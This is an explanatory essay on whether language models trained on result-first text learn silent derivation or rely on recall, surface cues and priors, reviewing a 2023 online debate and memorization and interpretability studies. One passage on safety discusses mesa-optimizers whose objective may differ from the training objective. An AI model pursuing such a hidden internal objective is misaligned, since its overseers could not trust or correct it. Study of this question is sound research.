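# Can Recall and Shortcuts Predict Stated Conclusions Without Reasoning?

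## The argument from result-first text and the skeptical reply

A language model acquires most of its abilities by predicting text. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic train a neural network to guess what comes next at every point in trillions of words from web pages, books, papers and computer code. Much of this text is result-first, meaning that it states a conclusion before, or without, the evidence or steps that support it. A headline comes before the news story, an abstract comes before the experiments, and an answer key often contains no working. Several people have argued that a model can predict result-first text well only by working out the conclusion inside the network, and that training on it therefore builds something that reasons. Skeptics reply that the model can guess the conclusion in ways that take much less computation.

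### How a model learns to predict

In next-token prediction, a language model estimates, at each position in a text, how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token can be a word, a piece of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. The machine-learning author Sebastian Raschka explains that shifting the text's sequence of tokens by one place makes every token the target for the ones before it, so nobody has to label the data.

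Training needs a number for how bad a prediction was. That number is the cross-entropy loss: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.9 on the right token means a loss of about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 means 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 means 4.6. Suppose that after some stretch of text the next token is x with true probability p(x), while the model gives it q(x). The average loss at that point is

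−Σ p(x) log q(x) = −Σ p(x) log p(x) + Σ p(x) log [p(x)/q(x)]

No model can reduce the first term on the right, which measures how unpredictable the text is given what precedes it. The second term is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals p. So "the best prediction" has an exact meaning, q = p, which doesn't depend on how much computation the prediction takes.

Training changes the network through a very long series of gradient steps. After each batch of text, an algorithm calculates whether raising or lowering each weight (one of the billions of adjustable numbers in the network) would reduce the loss on that batch, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss: new weights = old weights − η × gradient, where η is a small step size. The gradient describes the loss only near the current weights, so it contains no information about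 a far more accurate set of weights that may exist a long way off.

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to next-token prediction. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process each token through a fixed number of layers. The largest version of GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 96. Later layers can use what earlier layers computed for the preceding tokens, but the number of layers still limits how many sequential steps the model can perform before making a prediction. A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, because each written token adds another forward pass. In result-first text, the conclusion comes before any written steps, so any steps the model takes to predict it must happen within the layers.

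### The argument

As a set of premises, the argument runs like this:

1. Some text states conclusions before their grounds, or without them.
2. The loss is lower for a model that predicts the conclusion at the point where the text states it.
3. The best prediction at that point requires deriving the conclusion: computing it from facts or premises through intermediate results on which the answer depends.
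4. Training moves the model toward the best prediction.

Therefore training on such text builds silent derivation, that is, derivation inside the network before the answer comes out, with no written steps.

This argument is a reconstruction, and its best-known pieces date from the spring of 2023, in the weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) asked readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting the next word of everything on the internet. Some of that text is the results section of a scientific paper, or a news story about a particular day's events, and perhaps no human could have predicted those words in advance. The internet probably also contains a list of products of two primes, each followed by its factors. Whoever made the list only had to multiply, but a predictor that has seen only the product must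 factor it, and nobody knows a practical way to do that for large primes on an ordinary computer. Pairs of a hash and its original text raise the same difficulty, because a hash is easy to compute and very hard to reverse. Yudkowsky did not think GPT would succeed at this. He concluded that predicting a text can take more intelligence than writing it did, and added that people work on their texts for hours or days while the network gets only its stack of layers for each token.

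Tom Shlomi, in a comment under Yudkowsky's post, came closest to the argument as numbered above. Another commenter, titotal, had asked how a GPT that had seen only human chess games would fare against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any person, and expected Stockfish to win easily. Shlomi replied that a predictor of events in their causal order could do no better than the process it predicts, but that text often puts outcomes before the events that produced them. He said that a good enough predictor trained on games where the winner is listed before the moves can play at a superhuman level when prompted with a line announcing that White wins. He added that one trained on texts that list the outputs of logic circuits before the inputs would be an NP oracle, a device that immediately solves any problem whose solutions are quick to check.

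The circuit case is mathematically sound. Running a circuit forward takes one pass through its gates, but finding an input that yields a given output can, as far as anyone knows, require trying nearly all 2ⁿ settings of n input bits. The chess case is weaker. By Bayes' rule, a perfect predictor given the header "White wins" assigns each White move a probability proportional to how often humans play it times how often White wins after it. Suppose humans choose a dull move 90% of the time and win half of those games, and choose a brilliant one 10% of the time and win three quarters. The header raises the brilliant move's probability from 10% to about 14%. Small shifts like this add up over forty moves, so the play should be somewhat better than the average in the data, but it isn't guaranteed to be better than the best human's. titotal was also unconvinced, and wrote that a GPT that learned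 what a winning game looks like would still be pattern matching on human games.

The prime and circuit lists also differ from headlines and abstracts because they give an outcome and require the model to work back to the causes. In an abstract, the model has to predict the outcome itself, and much of the evidence that would settle it comes later or never appears. The model can derive the conclusion silently only if the earlier text and the facts stored in its weights supply enough premises. If a chess record begins with the winner's name, for example, the model has no moves to reason from, so its best prediction is based on the rate at which White wins, adjusted for any information already given about the players.

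The most famous illustration of premise 3 puts the conclusion last, so it is not an example of result-first text. It comes from a conversation between Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip company NVIDIA, the day after GPT-4's launch. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023) reports Sutskever's view that a network trained to predict the next word learns a representation of the process that produced the text. His example is in the transcript that Alan Thompson (2023) published as *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever*. On the last page of a detective novel with a complicated plot, the detective gathers everyone and announces that he will reveal who committed the crime, and the model must predict the next word, which is the name. The clues all precede the name, so the model has the grounds for the conclusion and lacks only the detective's reasoning.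 Sutskever held that better prediction of such words goes with more understanding of the text. He was more careful about reasoning, which he called a not very well-defined concept. He said that asking the network to think out loud had proven extremely effective, and that it remained to be seen how far the basic network would go.

*Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It*, gives a cleaner example. A student asks a physics professor a question, the professor thinks in silence, and the transcript records only the answer, without the steps that led to it. According to the page, a model that can predict the professor's novel answer the first time it appears must be able to do novel reasoning about physics at least as well as the professor, and rote memorization "doesn't get you very far". The argument relies heavily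 on the words "novel" and "first time", which rule out by stipulation the case in which the same answer was already in the training data. How often real text meets that condition is an empirical question.

Premise 4 gets the least defence of the four, though an analogy with the brain gives it some support. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares next-token training to predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience that the brain constantly predicts its next sense-data and adjusts its synapses toward whatever would have predicted them best. If the theory is right, pressure to predict has already helped to produce a brain that can reason. That makes the premise possible, but it doesn't show that gradient steps on internet text will also produce reasoning.

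The question matters for safety because a lot of text records the decisions of people who plan. A general's order, a company's announcement and a grandmaster's move all state the outcome of a search through alternatives that the text leaves out. If predicting the outcome required carrying out the search, then training a model purely to predict might produce an inner optimizer. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) counts a system as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or the like for ones that score high on an explicitly represented objective. Training is itself an optimizer, since it searches for weights with a low loss. If the resulting network is also an optimizer, the paper calls it a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one used in training. *If Anyone Builds It* treats something like this as likely, because a model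 predicting a complicated world would need internal parts that steer its own attention to the relevant parts of the problem, though steering attention is less than searching for plans. If shortcuts are enough to predict what planners conclude, this argument for expecting an inner optimizer is much weaker, but one could still arise in other ways, such as through the reinforcement learning that companies now apply after the prediction stage.

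### The reply

A model might predict the name on the detective's last page without following the clues. If the novel is famous, reviews and plot summaries have named the murderer many times, and the model can recall the name because training stored it in the weights. In an obscure novel, the author may keep mentioning the gardener for no apparent reason. That is a surface cue, a feature of the wording that tends to accompany the conclusion without being a reason for it. The model can also use a prior, the base rate for mysteries in general, in which the culprit is seldom someone who first appears on the last page. Recall, surface cues and priors are all shortcuts, since they skip the steps from grounds to conclusion.

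The skeptic uses them against premise 3. The mathematically best prediction may well need derivation, but one almost as good may not. With seven suspects and no information, the loss on the name is log 7, about 1.95. A cue that puts 60% on the right suspect lowers it to 0.51, and a full solution held with 95% confidence lowers it to 0.05. In this made-up case, the cue alone provides about three quarters of the possible reduction in loss. One would have to measure whether real conclusions are similar.

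Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, made a broader objection in the comments under Yudkowsky's post. He agreed that text prediction is, in the limit, a task of unlimited difficulty, but argued that the same is true of predicting one's own sensory input, which is part of what human brains do. With no bounds on performance, that task would amount to understanding everything understandable in the observable universe. Humans and GPTs have limited resources, so both face a problem Kulveit called cognitive economy, which is deciding where to use those resources to reduce prediction error. Yudkowsky had written that the loss function "would like" GPT to be clever enough to predict on the fly a rap battle that took a human an hour to write. Kulveit replied that you can infer very little about what a system will do from what its loss function "would like", just as you can't learn much about people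 who try to predict winning lottery numbers from the difficulty of the task.

This is an objection to premise 4, the claim that training moves toward the best prediction. A bounded learner moves toward the best prediction within its limits, and effort that goes into a rare and difficult conclusion is unavailable for the many other predictions it has to make. In *Some intuitions about large language models*, Jason Wei labels parts of a sentence about the transformer, "initially proposed in 2017, that relies", by the kind of task each one sets. The year is factual recall, the comma after it is comma prediction, "that" is grammar, and "relies" is "impossible task?". Wei still thinks that this mixture forces a model to learn a lot about language, perhaps even reasoning, but the loss measures the prediction of a comma on the same scale as the prediction of a conclusion.

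Economy can also favour derivation because, as Kulveit noted in his own comment, the simplest way to predict a person's systematic errors is often to emulate the process that led to them. The same goes for correct conclusions that follow from their grounds by a short and regular route. One procedure covers all million sums of two whole numbers between 0 and 999, so a network with limited capacity could do better to learn the procedure than to store the answers. The objection therefore still allows for some derivation, but it rules out inferring that training produces something merely because it would give the best prediction.

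Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gave the sharpest counterexample in the same thread under Yudkowsky's post. In his example, a rock-paper-scissors player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher whose security depends on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. Optimal play requires breaking the cipher, so in some sense the game is much harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. But a trained player that wins 33% of its games does no better than one that picks moves at random, so the game's difficulty is no evidence of what the player has learned.

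Christiano's game can be written as text, with the encrypted move first and the plain move after it. It then fits premises 1 to 3 as well as the prime list does, but premise 4 fails completely. (The cipher has to mix random padding into each message; otherwise a player could encrypt all three moves with the public key and compare.) The loss gap is how much lower the loss would be with derivation than with the best shortcut. Here it is log 3 per move, or about 1.1, the largest possible when the three moves are equally likely. Despite this large gap, the learning signal, meaning the part of the gradient at the present weights that pushes toward derivation, is practically zero, because a small step toward breaking the cipher wins no extra games.

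Christiano expected predictors to become much smarter than humans in the limit. Whether a model's most useful thinking comes from predicting outcomes directly or from copying the steps that humans write down was, for him, a separate, empirical question. On the difficulty of the task, he objected that a model can keep improving at prediction almost indefinitely and that GPT-4 was nowhere near the end of that improvement. He thought reaching GPT-4's actual loss was probably much easier than reaching human-level performance at the human task.

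Shlomi had already conceded a weak point in his own example, that GPT-9 would almost certainly not be an NP oracle. He attributed this to the limits of training processes and architectures, since the loss function sets no such limit. In effect, he gave up premise 4 for circuits and kept the other three. There is evidence that the problem extends beyond ciphers and circuits. In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction*, Nagarajan and Bachmann (2024) argue that for certain classes of tasks, the usual training, in which the model always sees the true preceding tokens, can fail to learn an accurate next-token predictor.

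In the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he had been refuting only the narrower belief that a model trained on human text can't get smarter than the people who wrote it. His point was that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Sutskever disputed the same belief in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, and AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* argues against it with an example about doctors' writing. Kulveit agreed that human ability is not a ceiling and objected only to parts of the reasoning. Yudkowsky seems clearly right on this question. If predicting even one kind of text perfectly takes more than human ability, then the training objective still rewards improvement beyond the human level, whether or not premise 4 is true. The argument for silent derivation does need premise 4, because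 it concerns what training builds.

Later reviewers of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* disagreed about this shift. One of them saw a motte-and-bailey, a bold claim that its defender swaps for a modest one under pressure, because the title is about what GPTs are while the post defends only a claim about their training task. The same reviewer thought that the abilities of a model trained only on human text had become an academic question by 2024, since companies had added synthetic data and other training techniques. That goes a little far, because models still acquire most of their knowledge from training on prediction. Another commenter defended the post as a claim about the gradient, that at roughly human ability the loss on these hard texts still slopes toward greater ability. Yudkowsky's examples don't establish that, because they show only that a lower loss exists, and in Christiano's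 game a lower loss exists with no slope leading to it.

A model can learn to predict the culprit in a detective novel more gradually than it can learn to break a cipher, because partial reasoning already lowers its loss. With seven equally likely suspects, ruling out just one cuts the loss from 1.95 to 1.79, and further clues can lower it more. The argument from result-first text holds only if partial reasoning also helps predict ordinary abstracts, headlines and answer keys, and if shortcuts have not already achieved all of that improvement.

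## Telling recall, surface cues, priors and derivation apart

A correct prediction looks the same however the model arrived at it. Suppose a medical paper is titled "Drug X for preventing relapse in depression: a randomised placebo-controlled trial in 400 patients", and its abstract opens "Drug X reduced relapse". After "Drug X", the model has to divide its probability between "reduced" and continuations such as "did not reduce". It can do this by recall, surface cue, prior or derivation, each of which uses different information.

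### One abstract, four routes

Recall works only if earlier text stated the same conclusion. A press release or conference report may have announced the result of this trial months before the abstract appeared. If those texts had been missing from the training data, the model could not have recalled the result. Recalling the result for drug X also does not provide the result for drug Y.

The title may contain a surface cue. For example, titles that begin "Efficacy of" may precede good results more often than titles that begin "A trial of". The phrase counts as a cue, unlike the number of patients, because rewriting the title would not change how many patients relapsed.

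The prior here is the share of published antidepressant trials that report success. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments* followed 105 antidepressant trials using the files of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which include unpublished trials. The FDA considered 53 of them positive and 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 52 of the positive trials and 25 of the others. Ten of those 25 were reported as positive by omitting or switching outcomes, and five more had abstracts that presented the drug as effective. So 67 of the 77 published reports, or 87%, presented the drug as effective, while the FDA considered only 50% of all the trials positive. A model that predicts abstracts should use the 87%. The prior varies a great deal with the kind of trial. *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials*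 cites a review in which only 44 of 862 multicentre trials in intensive care reported a significant difference in deaths.

For a derivation, suppose the weights contain two facts about pharmacology: 40% of such patients relapse on placebo, and drugs of this class lower that to 27%. The expected difference is 13 percentage points. With 200 patients in each group, the standard error (the typical size of the chance variation in the observed difference) is

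√(0.40 × 0.60/200 + 0.27 × 0.73/200) ≈ 0.047

or 4.7 points. A result usually counts as statistically significant when it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, and this trial would get there about 79% of the time. With 50 patients in each group the standard error doubles, and the chance of success drops to about 28%. A model that derives its prediction should therefore react when the title gives a different number of patients.

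The model still has to predict what the abstract will state, which depends on which results get published as well as on the drug. If the FDA figures apply equally to large and small trials, a published abstract would claim success about 95% of the time for the 400-patient trial and about 78% of the time for the 100-patient one, which shrinks the gap from 51 points to 17. Selective publication therefore makes the prior stronger, and reasoning from pharmacology and statistics adds less to the prediction.

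### Conclusions that nothing determines in advance

Even after the full calculation, the 400-patient trial has a 21% chance of failing through bad luck in which patients relapse. The new drug's true effect is also unknown, which is why a trial is needed. A conclusion is undetermined to the extent that what is known beforehand doesn't settle it. People debating result-first text often overlook this case and assume that a clever enough reader could have worked out every conclusion.

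Lead investigators forecast the results of their own trials poorly, though they are about as well placed as anyone to foresee them. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked lead investigators for the probability that their newly registered trial would reach significance on its main outcome. For the 104 trials with known results, the average forecast was 59.6%, but only 43.3% succeeded. The Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, was 0.25, the same as always answering 50%. Still, in a random pair of one successful and one unsuccessful trial, the successful one had the higher forecast about 76% of the time. The poor score was due to overconfidence, so the study doesn't show that the results were unforeseeable. Only 16.7% of the investigators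 approached sent in forecasts, and those who did may not be typical.

After an undetermined result is published, a model can recall it from later text, but derivation can still give only a probability. A model that predicts such a result confidently and correctly has therefore almost certainly seen it or been lucky. Training on the result strengthens memory, and it rewards derivation only as far as derivation improves the odds. A high loss on such text doesn't indicate poor reasoning, because it belongs to the part of the cross-entropy that no model can reduce.

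### Tests that separate the routes

Researchers can change the question, the context, the date or the network itself and see whether the prediction changes. In the ideal case, the routes respond like this:

| Route | Edit that changes the meaning | Paraphrase | Question or context removed | Outcome later than the training data | Intermediate result erased in the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
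| Recall | Old answer stays | Answer may be lost | Answer may survive | Fails | No effect |
| Surface cue | Old answer stays while the cue does | Fails if the cue goes | Works if the cue remains | Works | No effect |
| Prior | Old answer stays | Same answer | Same answer | Works | No effect |
| Derivation | New correct answer | Same answer | Fails | Works if the premises are old enough | Fails |

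A large removal test on drug trials shows that real cases are messier. In the single-author preprint *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, Koyun (2026) compiled 9,996 comparisons between a treatment group and a comparison group from 7,207 registered trials. In the main test, language models predicted the difference between the groups for 878 of these comparisons, once from the full trial plan and once with every field that identified the treatment hidden. Compared with a constant guess, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 reduced squared error by 57% when it was shown the treatment and by 46% when it wasn't, so about four fifths of its apparent skill at predicting drug effects remained when the treatment was hidden.

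Not all of that should be credited to shortcuts. With the drug hidden, the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 named the correct drug class 45% of the time, against 2% by chance, because a trial's disease, outcome measure and entry criteria reveal a lot about the drug. A model could infer the class and then work out the likely effect. Removal tests are sound only if the researcher also checks how well the model can reconstruct what is missing.

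Koyun also swapped the two groups, which reversed the direction of Sonnet's prediction in 86% of the cases where it had predicted a noticeable difference. Following the rule "the new drug beats the placebo" would produce the same reversals, so they don't show understanding. Replacing the treatment with an unrelated drug, such as the allergy medicine loratadine, made the predictions much worse than hiding the drug did, so the model was using the drug's identity. But this doesn't show whether it used knowledge of how the drug works or a memory of how it performed.

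Testing a model on events after its training cutoff can rule out memory of the outcome. *Did the Model Forecast It, or Already Know It?* (Siu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked six open models which proteins would become the target of a first clinical trial for a given disease in a given year. The models answered yes or no without writing any steps, and the researchers ranked the candidates by the probability of a yes. A real target outranked a decoy roughly 72 to 77% of the time. For trials that began after a model's training cutoff, the figure fell by at most 3.5 points, so memory of the trials contributed little. But simply ranking proteins by the number of related diseases for which they had already reached trials scored 75%. Success on trials after the cutoff therefore excludes recall of the event, but it could come from either a prior or derivation.

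The test also depends on knowing the cutoff, which was only approximate for four of the six models, and on keeping later evidence out. When Siu and colleagues supplied evidence from an up-to-date database, one model's score on trials after its cutoff rose from 77 to 94%, mostly because the evidence now included the trial being predicted. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) uses a sharper design, comparing an older and a newer model of the same family on prediction-market questions that were settled between their two cutoffs. Only the newer model could have seen those outcomes, so memory should give it an advantage in that window and nowhere else. These windows can contain few usable questions. One pair of Claude models had 480 and another had 51. Koyun also had few cases, with 217 comparisons completed after the cutoff of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On these, seeing the drug reduced the error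 by 1% (confidence interval −10 to 12%), which is compatible with no knowledge of drugs and with a fair amount of it.

### Correct answers with no reasoning trace

Meaning-changing edits and paraphrases work best together, because recall and derivation should respond to them in opposite ways. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used both to test answers given without written reasoning, where any derivation had to be silent. They gave 250 school mathematics problems in 11 languages to three models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. These models normally write a long chain of thought, but the researchers forced them to answer with an empty one. They kept the problems that a model solved at least once in ten tries and made two new versions of each. One version changed a single number, typically by one or two, and the other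 reworded the problem but kept every number.

After the number change, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and 37% of the Swahili ones, while the smallest gave it to 52% of the Swahili ones. On the reworded problems, the largest model answered 81% correctly in English and 83% in Swahili, while the smallest answered 45% correctly in Swahili. Liu and colleagues conclude that the models memorized some answers but mostly recomputed them.

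The 32% probably overstates the amount of memory. A check with another model found that around 10% of the edits had left the correct answer unchanged, and even when the largest model could write out its steps, it matched the old English answer 20% of the time. But the evidence for recomputing is weaker than it looks, because a model that had stored each answer under the set of numbers in the problem could pass both tests without doing any arithmetic. It would still find the answer after a rewording, which keeps the numbers, but would stop giving the old answer once a number changed. The published figures count only matches with the old answer, and a model that fell back on guessing would also stop matching it. Knowing how often the models reached the new correct answer would settle whether they recomputed. The study does make it unlikely that most of these answers came from memory of the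 exact wording.

### Wrong answers that depend on the right method

In causal intervention, researchers locate an intermediate result in a network's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer), erase or replace it, and see whether the answer changes. They usually use multi-hop questions, which combine separately stored facts. To answer "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?", a model needs to find the mentor, called the bridge entity, and then that person's crush. Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of this research, that models often compute and use the bridge entity but also often skip it. If a model answers wrongly once the bridge entity is removed, that looks like direct evidence of derivation.

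*Reason to Rote* complicates this reading. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on four-digit additions and on two-hop questions like the one about Adam, and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. No method leads to these answers, so the network can only memorize them. In the addition task, the network first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the true sum for nearly all the corrupted examples, although training had given it only the wrong answers for them. After step 5,000 it began to learn the wrong answers, and by the end it reproduced them nearly perfectly while also solving new additions nearly perfectly.

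The network still did the addition when it could have just looked up a memorized answer. When the researchers read its provisional answer from the third of its four layers, it matched the first digit of the true sum in about half of the corrupted examples and the memorized digit in about a tenth. One layer later, it almost always matched the memorized digit. In the two-hop task, the memorized wrong answers also depended on an intermediate result, the bridge entity, even though recall doesn't require one. Erasing it made those answers substantially less likely, but damaged the correct answers more.

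For addition, Du and colleagues traced the mechanism to individual neurons. The most influential neuron for the false equation 3536 + 4028 = 6108 responds strongly to sums in certain ranges, including the one that contains the true answer, 7564. Its overall pattern was nearly unchanged after memorization, but its activation for this one pair of numbers had dropped from 2.07 to 0.18. They call such exceptions "outlier heuristics". When they restored the earlier activations, the network lost most of its memorized errors and still added correctly.

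These are tiny networks trained on artificial tasks, and a large model trained on internet text may store things differently. Still, the result is a counterexample to the general rule that transformers have cleanly separate memory and reasoning systems. It also shows that an answer can depend on an intermediate result without following from the facts. Evidence of derivation therefore needs both causal intervention, to establish that dependence, and changed premises, which alone can establish that the answer follows the premises.

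### Cases on the boundary

A pupil adding 3,536 and 4,028 remembers that 6 and 8 make 14, writes down the 4 and carries the 1 to the next column. Each step is recall, but the whole is a derivation, because the answer depends on intermediate results (the carried digits) and nobody told the pupil that the sum is 7,564. A hundred remembered digit sums and a rule for carrying are enough to add any of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers. A model can get some digits right with only part of this procedure. In the addition task in *Reason to Rote*, both numbers lie between 1,000 and 4,999, so a model that remembers only the sums of the 16 possible pairs of leading digits can narrow the first digit of the answer to two candidates and guess it correctly about half the time.

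Many narrow heuristics can also combine into a method. A neuron that responds to sums between 7,000 and 9,000 narrows the answer to about two thousand candidates, but enough neurons with different ranges narrow it to one. If together they give the right answer for every pair of numbers, it would be odd to deny that the network adds just because it doesn't carry digits. Often, though, the heuristics don't cover every case. Pan and colleagues describe work by Lin and colleagues in which models doing silent arithmetic treated the order of operations as irrelevant. This worked on problems with a fixed template but failed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

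An experienced doctor may recognise an illness at a glance and only afterwards find the reasons. The doctor may not go through any reasoning steps at that moment, although years of slower reasoning and corrected mistakes made the glance reliable. Whether this counts as a shortcut depends on what the doctor reacts to. A rash is evidence of the illness, while the name of the referring clinic is closer to a surface cue. Changing one while keeping the other fixed would show which one a doctor or a model relies on.

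The calculation for drug X used a formula found in any statistics textbook. A model that applied it would recall the method but derive the conclusion, because no earlier text gave the chance of success for these particular numbers. Nearly all derivation involves some recall, of facts as well as methods. The argument from result-first text depends on whether the model had already memorized the conclusion itself.

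These cases suggest treating derivation as a matter of degree. A reasonable measure is the share of meaning-changing edits after which the model gives the new correct answer. A list of memorized sums scores close to zero, column addition scores close to one, and heuristics that ignore order score in between, depending on how varied the edits are. A network's score can also change during training. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which a circuit that generalizes gradually replaces one that memorizes.

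### Whether "reasoning" is the wrong word

A more radical position is that the question makes no sense for transformers. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, notes that common definitions describe reasoning as thinking about something logically and systematically. A language model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum context length, and it maps each possible context to a probability distribution over the next token, which makes it a Markov kernel. Training fits the kernel to the statistics of text and doesn't enforce any logical rule. On this view, apparent logic is an approximate invariance: the kernel tends to treat logically equivalent contexts alike because they have similar continuations in the training data. Højer would replace the word "reasoning" with "inference" in the statistical sense, which roughly means prediction from data and is a much weaker notion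 than derivation.

The description is correct, but it also fits a program that checks proofs of limited length, which maps each input to a distribution over outputs that puts all its probability on the right verdict. We therefore can't tell how a system computes its output from the fact that it is a Markov kernel, and the dispute over derivation is about how the output is computed. Højer also points out that models often change their answers when irrelevant details change, and takes this as a sign that they follow no logical process. The networks in *Reason to Rote* are a counterexample, since they computed the true sum internally and then output something else. People are inconsistent in similar ways, as the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, whom Højer cites, showed.

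Højer is right that the loss never rewards logic for its own sake, which is a good reason to doubt that training on conclusions must produce it. The paper also proposes two useful measures. The first is how much a model's predictions change when the text is reworded without changing its logic, which is close to what a paraphrase test estimates. The second is how much probability the model gives to a conclusion that follows from its context by a given rule. A model that had memorized the conclusion would do as well on the second measure as one that derived it, so that measure would have to include cases with changed premises.

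## When a stated conclusion can be recalled

When a model can recall a conclusion, recall predicts it better than any other method, because it works even for results that nobody could have foreseen. A model's ability to recall a conclusion depends mostly on how often the conclusion appears in its training data.

### Why a single appearance is worth nothing

In training, the model predicts a document before the algorithm uses it to adjust the weights. If an abstract occurs once in the data and no other text gives its result, the gradient step may store the result in the weights, but only after the model has predicted the abstract. Storing it then doesn't lower the training loss, because no later text repeats the result.

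Write ℓ₀ for the loss on a conclusion without any memory of it, and ℓₖ for the loss after k earlier encounters. If the training data state the conclusion N times, memory saves a total of

(ℓ₀ − ℓ₁) + (ℓ₀ − ℓ₂) + … + (ℓ₀ − ℓ_{N−1})

With N = 1 there are no terms, so the saving is zero. But a model that can derive a conclusion lowers its loss even the first time the conclusion appears, and it can use the same method on conclusions that no text has stated before.

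In the detective novel with seven equally likely suspects, ℓ₀ is 1.95. Suppose the model learns the murderer's name all at once after 50 mentions. If reviews and plot summaries mention it 200 times, memory reduces the loss by 1.95 on each of the last 150 mentions, or by about 290 in total. If the murderer in an obscure novel is mentioned only eight times, memory doesn't reduce the loss because the model hasn't learned the name.

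Each step of gradient descent makes the current text more likely, whether or not its conclusion will recur, so training pushes a little toward memorizing every document. Later steps on other text change the same weights and tend to gradually erase what was memorized unless further training reinforces it.

A conclusion can recur in copies of the document, in press coverage, in papers that cite it, or in a second pass over the whole dataset. Developers usually delete near-identical copies before training, but press coverage and citing papers remain because their wording differs. Only statements that come before the abstract in training can help a model recall its conclusion. In shuffled data, if N documents state a result, including the abstract, on average (N − 1)/2 of them come before the abstract. For example, if four citing papers state the result, on average two of them come before the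 abstract.

All this makes it easier to recall capital cities, election winners and quiz answers, which many pages repeat. It helps much less with the conclusion of an ordinary abstract, because the press rarely covers the study and a paper that cites it may mention only its topic or method.

### How many repetitions a fact needs

Stating a conclusion twice in the training text is probably too few times for a model to recall it. *What the Loss Curve Misses* (2026), a comparison of number formats for training, inserted biographies into the training text and counted the model's exposures to each fact. In natural text, the models rarely learned facts after eight or fewer exposures, and recall rose mainly between about 10 and 100. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) inserted invented facts into the training data of models with 360 million parameters. Accuracy on multiple-choice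 questions rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, quickly up to about 300 and hardly at all beyond about 1,000.

These counts come from particular experimental set-ups, and large models need fewer repetitions. Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) found in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* that models reproduce more of their training data word for word when the model is larger, there are more copies of the text, or the prompt quotes more of the original. Each relationship is roughly logarithmic, so going from 10 copies to 100 increases the amount reproduced about as much as going from 100 to 1,000.

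Rare facts also have little effect on the loss. *What the Loss Curve Misses* compares two models, one trained with 4-bit numbers and one with 16-bit numbers. The 16-bit model learned facts from fewer exposures. On synthetic data, the difference in loss on the facts was 0.32 when every fact counted equally. It shrank to 0.04 when facts were weighted by how often they appeared in training, because half of the relevant tokens belonged to facts that both models had seen 256 times and knew. A model can thus be much worse at recalling rare conclusions with almost no increase in its overall loss.

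Recall also depends on the format of the repetitions. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026), models learned artificial facts written as plain statements and then had to complete the same facts in another format, such as a list. When all the training facts were plain statements, the models got 0% right in the list format. The score rose to 38% when 5% of the facts appeared in the test formats, and to 74% when 20% did, even though none of these were the facts being tested. Rewording 5% of the facts as other plain statements raised the score to only 0.3%. Web text mixes many formats, so models trained on it are unlikely to fail completely. Still, a model that learned a result from a news story may fail to produce it where the paper's abstract states it.

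### Quiz answers and rare facts

A system can answer a test question by recall if it saw nearly the same question in training. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, examined three popular sets of factual questions, each split into training and test questions. Between 58 and 72% of the test answers were also answers to training questions. Annotators checked 1,000 test questions from each set and found that 28 to 34% had a paraphrase with the same answer among the training questions. In a sample of these pairs, 81% differed by only one or two words.

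Lewis and colleagues split the test questions by this overlap. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers on one of the three sets, Natural Questions, which contains questions people typed into a search engine.

| System | Same question in training | Only the answer in training | Neither in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, 11 billion parameters, from memory | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
| BART, from memory | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
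| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |
| Fusion-in-Decoder, with Wikipedia passages | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |

The copying program can't produce a new answer, yet it scored 26.7% on this set overall, about the same as BART's 26.5%. So a benchmark score can come almost entirely from recall. The gap between the columns probably exaggerates the effect, because common answers such as countries and famous people appear more often in the overlapping questions and are easier anyway. T5's 9.4% on new questions with new answers doesn't show that it derived those answers either. T5 was trained on a great deal of web text before any quiz questions, and a fact such as a person's birthplace has to be learned from text.

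These systems are old and small, and the problem now arises in web text rather than in quiz training sets. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes et al., 2024) cites several studies that found large parts of common benchmarks in training data. One showed that reworded test questions in the training data can raise a model's score even though string matching misses them.

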